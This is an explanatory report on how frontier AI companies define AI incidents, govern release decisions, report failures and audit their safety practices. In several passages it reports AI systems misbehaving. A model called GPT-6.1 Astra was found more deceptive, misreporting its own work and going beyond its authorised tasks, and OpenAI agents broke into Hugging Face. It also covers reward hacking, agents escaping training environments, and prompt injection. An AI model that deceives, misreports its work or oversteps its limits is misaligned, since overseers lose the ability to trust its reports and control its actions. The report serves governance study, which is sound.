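# Governance, staff training and incident response in frontier AI companies

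## Frontier AI companies and what counts as an AI incident

Frontier AI companies develop AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like airlines and power station operators, these companies need rules for who may approve, pause or stop work, staff who know what to do when a system fails, and a way to tell the people affected, the authorities and the public. Boards, executives, safety teams, auditors and on-call engineers share that work. Most of these arrangements are only a few years old, and the people who run them do not yet agree on what the most basic term, "AI incident", means.

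An AI incident usually means an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. Some definitions also include events that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that the definition affects what organisations monitor, report, classify and investigate, and that once a law uses the term, the definition also determines who has which legal obligations, and to whom.

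### Four stages at which a model can fail

The life of a model runs through training, evaluation, internal deployment and public release, though the stages overlap and a company may repeat them.

In training, the model first learns to predict large amounts of text. The company then sets it tasks and rewards good results. Much of this later training now involves agents, which are models that act through software tools. They run commands, write and execute code, and work for long stretches with little supervision. One known malfunction is reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing the task as its developers intended. An agent that can get out of its training environment can affect other people's systems before the company releases it. Training can also cause more ordinary harm, since using copyrighted material may break the law.

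During evaluation, staff or outside testers measure the model's capabilities, including dangerous ones such as helping with cyberattacks. To find a capability's limit, testers often weaken the model's safeguards first, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could have done. The company is then running its newest model in its least restrained form. US officials considered this stage in their October 2026 guidance. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) singled out pre-deployment agents "with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems unavailable to the public.

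Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it. Employees may use the model to write production code or run experiments, and for this work they may give it access to internal systems that customers' copies would not have. Outsiders usually learn of a failure during internal deployment only if the company tells them.

Public release brings many more users, some of them malicious, and situations that no tester thought of. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes the case of a $25.6 million fraud that criminals committed with the help of such systems. Most existing work on incidents concentrates on this last stage. Sidhu and colleagues, for instance, limit their treatment of monitoring to systems already in use. As a result, practices are least developed for the earlier stages,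 where outsiders see least.

### Two definitions, and an event that divides them

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. For the OECD, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm must be one of the following:

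- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss.

An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly have led to one of these harms but did not. The OECD classifies an incident that causes death or comparable harm as a "serious AI incident". It defines an "AI disaster" as a serious AI incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

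The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors work from published reports. The current version of its rules, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The editors use "alleged" because they do not adjudicate every claim. As a rough test of whether an AI system is implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If so, the event does not belong in the database. They file cases of only potential harm under "issues". For example, when researchers showed that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software, the editors did not count this as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

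The two definitions classify one of the guide's examples differently. A robot begins to move dangerously, and a nearby worker cuts the power before it hits anyone. In the database, this is an incident because an outside intervention stopped a chain of events that was heading towards injury. Under the OECD definition, it is a hazard because nobody was harmed. If the robot had hit the worker, it would be an incident under both definitions.

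If the robot instead detected its own abnormal movement and shut itself down, the database's editors would usually not count this even as near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. Under the OECD's wording it could still be a hazard, since the malfunction could plausibly have led to an injury. A company that moved its records from one scheme to the other would therefore have to reassess many of them.

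Both collections also depend on publicity. The OECD's public monitor starts from news coverage, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. For example, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, if the system first labels an event an incident but two of its three news articles read like descriptions of a hazard, the label changes to hazard. This is a reasonable way to process large amounts of news, but it cannot detect a failure in an unreleased model that never reached the press. Counts from either source are therefore poor evidence about what happens inside frontier AI companies.

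### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could plausibly have become an incident but did not. Safety engineers value near misses because they expose the same weaknesses as accidents do, with much less harm, and because an investigation is easier when at least one safeguard held. Aviation is the standard example. According to the AI Incident Database, which took the aviation industry as its model, fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry continually examines its own failures.

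Near misses are hard to define. A company running many agents will have too many to handle if it includes every command that a filter blocks, but its staff will miss most of what they could have learned if it includes only events that came within seconds of disaster. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a near miss and an incident as an open problem, and they found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI like those in mature high-risk industries. Outsiders have trouble classifying even public cases. In an older sample of 100 records in the AI Incident Database, annotators marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

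### Why cybersecurity categories fit poorly

Frontier AI companies already have security teams, which can draw on decades of written guidance. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces the American guidance from 1991 to the version that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finished in April 2025. An obvious option is to treat AI incidents as a type of cyber incident.

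The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers some AI incidents. It describes, in essence, an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security law or policy. Stealing a model or poisoning its training data fits this well. The definition fits less well when a company's own agent does something its operator never asked for, with no break-in and no compromised passwords. The second half might just stretch to cover this as a breach of company policy, but the procedures behind the definition are still designed for intruders.

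*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes dividing AI incidents into two categories. AI cybersecurity incidents are attacks on an AI system, while AI-induced incidents are those in which a system's misuse or malfunction causes harm. The second category includes reward hacking, hallucination, and criminals using a model to help build a weapon.

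The workshop's participants also discussed how ordinary incident response methods can fail when applied to AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that tools that watch networks and logins may miss a change in a model's behaviour. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services. Investigators may be unable to reproduce the event, because a model can respond differently under similar conditions. Each of these problems can also occur without AI, but an AI agent can cause all of them at once.

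### Control incidents

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) created a separate incident category for AI agents that act without instructions. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains the first official US definition of an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The term doesn't imply superhuman ability here, so "control incident" is enough without it.

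An event counts as an incident when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The event can occur in development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies do not require actual harm, so their definition is broader in this respect than the one Raunak and Cihon gave in May, under which all AI-induced incidents involve harm. A control near miss is an event that did not meet the agencies' definition but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

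The agencies distinguish a cyber incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without instruction. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an AI system making payments, messaging outsiders or moving physical machinery without authorisation.

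The definition depends on the word "uninstructed", which the agencies use for an action that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides commands in a web page, and an agent reads the page and obeys them. The agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model in which someone has deliberately planted a hidden trigger. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review say the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, and they expect the definition to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

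The exclusion is sound because an agent that obeys a thief and an agent that breaks its limits unprompted need different repairs, and recording them together would obscure how often agents break their limits unprompted. To victims, though, the damage looks much the same whether or not somebody instructed the agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains more generally that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The exclusion is also hard to apply in the first hours, when responders may not know whether anyone instructed the agent. A sensible company would start the same emergency procedure in both cases and classify the incident later.

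The definitions differ most clearly on the kind of event that frontier AI companies worry about. For example, an agent under test might get past its limits and reach an outside server, and a staff member halts it before it damages anything. Under the October definition, this is a control incident if the action was significant, a word the agencies leave undefined. Under the OECD definition, it is at most a hazard, unless the access itself caused a listed kind of harm. The event may or may not meet the AI Incident Database's near-harm test. That test requires that something independent of the system prevented the harm, but the database's idea of an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows, so the company's own monitoring staff might count as a working safeguard within the system. Legal definitions are narrower still and differ by jurisdiction.

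### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities, although people often use "reporting" for nearly everything a company does about an incident. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
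|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Ongoing, usually ahead of any particular event | Many-way, among companies, researchers and governments |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight by an authority | After an incident, within a set period | One-way, typically from company to authority |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Varies; mainly internal teams and affected parties |

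For example, if a company's AI agent enters another firm's systems, halting the agent and cancelling the credentials it used counts as response. Formally notifying the designated authority counts as reporting, whether the law requires the notice or the company gives it voluntarily. Later describing the weakness to competitors so that they can check their own systems counts as sharing.

The Forum's case for keeping these apart rests on incentives. If speaking candidly in a sharing group triggers a legal duty to report, companies will speak less candidly. If the deadline for reporting a root cause falls before investigators have found it, the authority will get early reports that are wrong. And a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to act on the reports. The Forum therefore wants narrow, precise triggers for mandatory reports and would leave most near misses to voluntary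 sharing. These are fair points about design, but they come from the companies that would have to file the reports, and narrow triggers would also spare those companies scrutiny.

Since March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and "capabilities of concern" such as model autonomy or help with biological weapons. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete security improvements at member firms, but does not name them. None of the categories clearly covers an agent that breaks its operator's limits without being instructed to, though model autonomy comes closest. Reports to governments go through other channels, and the Forum said at the NIST workshop that it has no role in mandatory reporting.

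### Where the practices come from

Most of the procedure comes from cybersecurity. The October guidance closely follows NIST's incident-response framework, from preparation to recovery, and adds steps for agents. The practice of collecting near misses and writing up failures so that competitors can learn from them comes from aviation. The Forum cites aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have had to organise the flow of information when the facts are uncertain and the stakes are high. Nuclear regulators also have a common scale for the severity of events, from a minor anomaly to a major accident. AI has no equivalent, and the agencies left severity scores for control incidents to future work.

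The companies' own promises date mainly from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and don't require companies to report incidents. Each company promises to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to keep its commitments, but decides for itself who has the authority to block a model.

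## How boards, committees and safety officers make decisions

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether to release a model. Safety staff advise them and a board can overrule them, much as in other large companies. Unusually, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and chooses its board, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of Anthropic's directors. The founders of both companies wanted protection against investors who might push them to cut corners. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable body above their management.

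### OpenAI: from test results to release

OpenAI describes its decisions in two overlapping documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, is the safety framework OpenAI wrote for its own purposes. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Under these rules, a release takes four steps.

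OpenAI's staff first run evaluations that approximate dangerous abilities. The company sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a new risk tier. In cybersecurity, for example, a model in the second of three tiers can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while one in the third can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. Scores can help rule out a tier but don't prove that a model belongs in it, so staff also consider other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model and tests by outside organisations, before making what the company calls a holistic judgment. OpenAI treats the test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

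The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. According to OpenAI, the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections.

In the third step, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also promises to record why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. A later reviewer can then compare the reasoning with what happened. But the executives responsible for the launch also decide how much risk is acceptable.

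OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and the committee now belongs to the Foundation's board. OpenAI (2025) described its job as oversight of major model releases. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, gave the board the right to reverse leadership's decisions, as ETV Bharat reported at the time, and the 2025 version kept that right. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general also had the company agree that the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release.

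A board can reverse a decision only if it learns of it in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company writes that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves unclear which decisions reach either body. The legal framework has a similar gap, because it covers internally deployed models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight.

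The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recommends that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the advisory group. This would give the group a veto and make it harder for executives under commercial pressure to approve a model over its objections. The group's members are employees, though, and those who fear losing their jobs for using the veto may not use it. An easier change would be to send every rejected recommendation to the board committee before launch.

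The Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, has a narrower role. It is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable general-purpose models in the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". Systemic risk here means the risk of severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI presents material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to both the Irish board and the Foundation's committee, and publishes its reasons within 30 days. The Irish directors could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but the framework doesn't let them stop a release elsewhere.

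All these bodies depend on the staff who run the tests, and outsiders can't easily tell how strong that staff is. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The same month, the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

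### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal testing found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform, without checking back for instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

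A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated GPT-6 Astra quite differently. It announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework, and that it would release the model with stronger safeguards. A company can limit a dangerous capability by restricting access and refusing certain requests. An agent that misreports its own work is harder to safeguard against, because users often rely on its reports to notice that something went wrong. On the public evidence, OpenAI was willing to release a more dangerous model that it thought it could control, but not one that it trusted less.

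Only part of the first of the four steps is public in this case. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* relays Jain's statement to the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper's report did not say which ones. The scores, the required standard and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation aren't public. There is also no public record of which executive made the decision, whether anyone argued for release, or whether the board committee reviewed the matter.

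It is also unclear whether employees could keep using the model. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that Jain told CNBC OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. A model could therefore fail the release standard and still pass the internal one. The Future of Life Institute had already urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before employees use a model widely.

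OpenAI announced the decision at a bad time, a day before its annual developer conference, where it usually presents new products. The harm to the company was limited, however, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, two smaller models had joined it the week before, and more were on the way. In November the company said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time, which sounds more like a delay than a cancellation. The case is good evidence that poor test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but little evidence about whether the board could stop a launch that management wanted, because there is no sign that management wanted this one.

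### Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and one disputed seat

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the filing it made public in October contains the fullest account of who controls it. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people affected by the company and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors legal protection if they turn down profitable but dangerous work, which Anthropic warns investors it may do. It also gives them wide discretion to decide what benefits humanity. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* cites Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit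 becomes costly.

Two special shares determine who Anthropic's directors are. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote them however many shares they buy. The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use the founders' share.

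Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to work through the directors they elect. HeadTopics reports that the trust fills three board seats directly but only nominates the person for a fourth. Nobody can appoint or remove that fourth director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Nasdaq companies normally need an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

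If the trustees concluded that management was about to release something reckless, they could replace three directors at once. The founders would have elected three others, so the vote could come down to the seventh director, whom the trustees cannot replace alone. The trust's four-of-seven majority is therefore less secure than it appears, although the seventh director owes the seat partly to the trust and might well side with it.

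The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. He regards the trust as a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. This seems about right, because the trust could seriously obstruct outside investors or founders who had lost the support of their staff, but would have much less power over founders and employees who agreed with one another and were wrong.

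If fewer than three founders remain in their group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders lose their special share, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, named after its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy's October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and shared it with the board and the trust. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's seven co-founders, became the officer that month. He can therefore speak to the chief executive as a near equal, unlike a mid-level safety manager, but he isn't independent of management.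 The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed corporation. The February 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists, as unranked examples, several internal councils that may review the response when a model nears a dangerous capability. The company has since extended the framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. Even so, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer. A council may well have the power to halt deployment in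 practice, but an employee with an urgent concern would need to know which one.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of the votes, so the board could not easily remove him. The Institute credits the company with a more detailed account of how it identifies risks, but asks it to create a way to audit whether staff follow the framework. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and Elon Musk holds concentrated power in both companies. The Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached risk threshold to a deployment decision, so the thresholds are effectively non-binding. It also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

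Z.ai, a Chinese developer then called Zhipu, promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Two years later the Institute found neither a published framework nor a clear governance structure, though it did find some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and handling threats from internal deployment. The Institute's reviewers think Z.ai largely defers to Chinese regulation. That may be enough for risks the regulators have foreseen, but outsiders cannot tell who inside the company would stop a model that met every rule and still looked dangerous.

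### Whether these bodies can restrain management

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had lost their confidence. They could do so because they had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped design. Altman returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the campaign that reversed the decision, in which Microsoft, the company's main investor, joined venture capitalists and OpenAI staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had dismissed Altman resigned.

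The 2023 board had full legal authority but lost because it needed employees and investors to go along with its decision. A safety committee that blocked a valuable model could meet the same resistance. It would probably be in a stronger position than the board was if it could point to test results and a written rule, because a decision based on a failed test is easier to defend to staff than one based on a general loss of confidence.

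When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's share structure partly supports his claim, because it gives the trustees no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. But if thezvi is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, Anthropic's charter gives them a formal version of the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board.

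A company can also restrain itself by promising to stop under certain conditions. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model's capabilities outran the company's safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that promise. As Semafor reported that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so the decision now also depends on how close its rivals are.

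The argument against one careful company pausing alone is that this does little good if less careful companies carry on, and may do harm if they take the lead. Anthropic takes a similar view of slowing AI development more generally. As thezvi reads the October filing, the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but considers the rest of its proposal for slowing down useful only if the whole industry takes part. This candour has some merit, since a pledge that a company would break under pressure gives false comfort.

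Critics reply that the change removes the promise in close races, where it mattered most. Executives are most tempted to accept weak safeguards in a close race, while a company with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind. Each competitor can also cite the others as its reason to continue, so nobody stops. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had likewise weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. The new condition is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to respect its own risk thresholds, which contains no exception for a close race.

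The critics are more convincing on whether the pledge still restrains management. A rule that lapses when a rival catches up leaves the decision with the executives, who also judge how large their lead is. Whether a lone pause would make the world safer is a harder question, and Anthropic could be right about it. As a middle course, the company could have kept the duty to pause and required the board, with the trust's agreement, to approve any exception and publish the reasons.

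The trust did not prevent the change. Under the 2024 policy, amendments required the board's approval after consultation with the trust, so either the trustees accepted the company's reasoning or their objections had no effect.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. His promise sounds stricter than the company's policy and makes no exception for competitors, but he named no test that would trigger a delay and no body that could enforce one. Companies sometimes stop without a binding pledge, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after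 incidents in 2026, but they then also choose when to start again.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest attempt to compare these arrangements. The Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, two of which bear on governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F against absolute standards, each in the domains they knew best. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domains.

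| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The Institute concludes that even the fuller safety frameworks that companies published ahead of legal deadlines have "weak teeth". Some lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. This conclusion agrees with what the companies' own documents show about OpenAI's advisory group and Google DeepMind's councils, so it doesn't depend on trusting the Institute's grades.

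The grades need more caution because only one of the four indicators under governance and accountability concerns a company's legal structure and mandate, while the other three concern whistleblowing. Anthropic's B is therefore not mainly an assessment of its trust, and a company could raise its grade considerably by publishing a better whistleblowing policy without giving its board any new power. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

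Companies also score higher on the index when they disclose more. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot always distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about them, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The Chinese companies' low grades may partly reflect limited disclosure, although the Institute gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation to reduce the bias. The Institute is also not neutral, since it campaigns for limits on advanced AI. One of its indicators, outside the two governance domains, is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

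The evidence also predates the 2026 events that tested these structures most. OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Anthropic made its share structure public in October.

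## Internal audit and outside checks

Most of what a board hears about safety comes from the executives it supervises. Banks and large listed companies reduce this dependence with internal auditors, who check the company's work and report directly to the board. As far as is publicly known, frontier AI companies have adopted little of this practice. They have relied more on outside organisations that test individual models, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let some outsiders work inside their companies.

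### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, promotes the three lines model. The first line consists of the teams whose work creates a risk and who are therefore responsible for managing it. At a frontier AI company, these include the engineers who carry out a large training run and decide what its agents can access. The second line sets limits for those teams and challenges their decisions. It includes safety teams that decide which tests a model must pass, and bodies like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. Auditors take no part in running the training or writing its rules.

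Suppose a company bars AI agents from accessing the internet during training unless the security team approves. An auditor would take a sample of past runs, compare their network settings with the approvals on file, and report how many runs had internet access without approval. If the security team had been approving requests without reading them because a deadline was near, neither the team nor the engineers would have much reason to tell the board.

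The lines are easily confused in AI companies because the people who understand a safeguard well enough to judge it are often the ones who built it. A researcher who designs a monitor for misbehaving agents is doing first-line work, and someone else should decide whether the monitor is good enough.

### Designing an internal audit function

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, start from ordinary audit practice. A chief audit executive assesses the company's risks and proposes an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months, which the board approves. The company then has to decide what the auditors cover, who they are, how often they conduct audits and what they may see. The paper distinguishes three levels of coverage.

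| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters hold up under attack | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, protection against theft of the model, incident response | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, whether warnings reach them, whether the company keeps its published commitments | Slowly | Low |

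Governance audits are cheap because they consist mostly of interviews and reading, but an auditor who only reads documents can miss a technical failure. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident procedures in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which intruders exploited. A system audit can establish whether staff would notice a successful attempt to get past a model's safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed. The paper therefore favours combining governance, system and model audits. Since outside organisations already test models, a company with no audit function would probably learn most by starting with governance and system audits.

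In-house auditors know the company and can see sensitive material without anyone sending it elsewhere. However, outsiders may doubt their impartiality, and the best-qualified candidates often come from the safety teams they would audit. They would need a cooling-off period before reviewing controls they had helped design. Contractors look more independent and can start sooner, but they need access to the company's secrets and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, with an employee running the audit programme and bringing in specialists for particular jobs. A company can also change its approach over time, as the British bank Monzo did. It outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with contractors, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

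Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. This is slow for AI, where major models have appeared roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model's safeguards could be three releases out of date. Threats change quickly too. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans still closely directed the cyberattacks involving its model. In November, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

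More frequent audits would take time from safety staff who are needed elsewhere. The paper's compromise is an annual governance review, extra audits after an incident or when a model crosses a risk threshold, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Software could continuously check things like logging, but someone would have to audit the software.

The hardest trade-off is how much access to give auditors. Professional standards entitle internal auditors to everything they need, but a leak of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could be catastrophic. Auditors can judge whether a control is well designed from organisation charts and written procedures alone, but they need interviews, incident records and often technical logs to find out whether it works. At Boeing, for example, audits related to the 737 MAX found that staff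 had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

Gomez and colleagues describe several ways to share material without handing it over, such as secure rooms, monitored sessions and time limits. OpenAI similarly set limits on time and volume when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examine the written reasoning of two of its models. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should say that they can offer only "limited" assurance, a professional term for a weaker conclusion.

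Internal auditors should report to the board or its audit committee, so that the managers they criticise cannot rewrite the findings. This protects the findings only as far as the board is independent, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can replace the directors. At OpenAI, auditors would naturally report to the Foundation's safety committee, because it can halt a release.

### What twelve companies promise in writing

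Few companies publicly commit to anything like this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the scores themselves.

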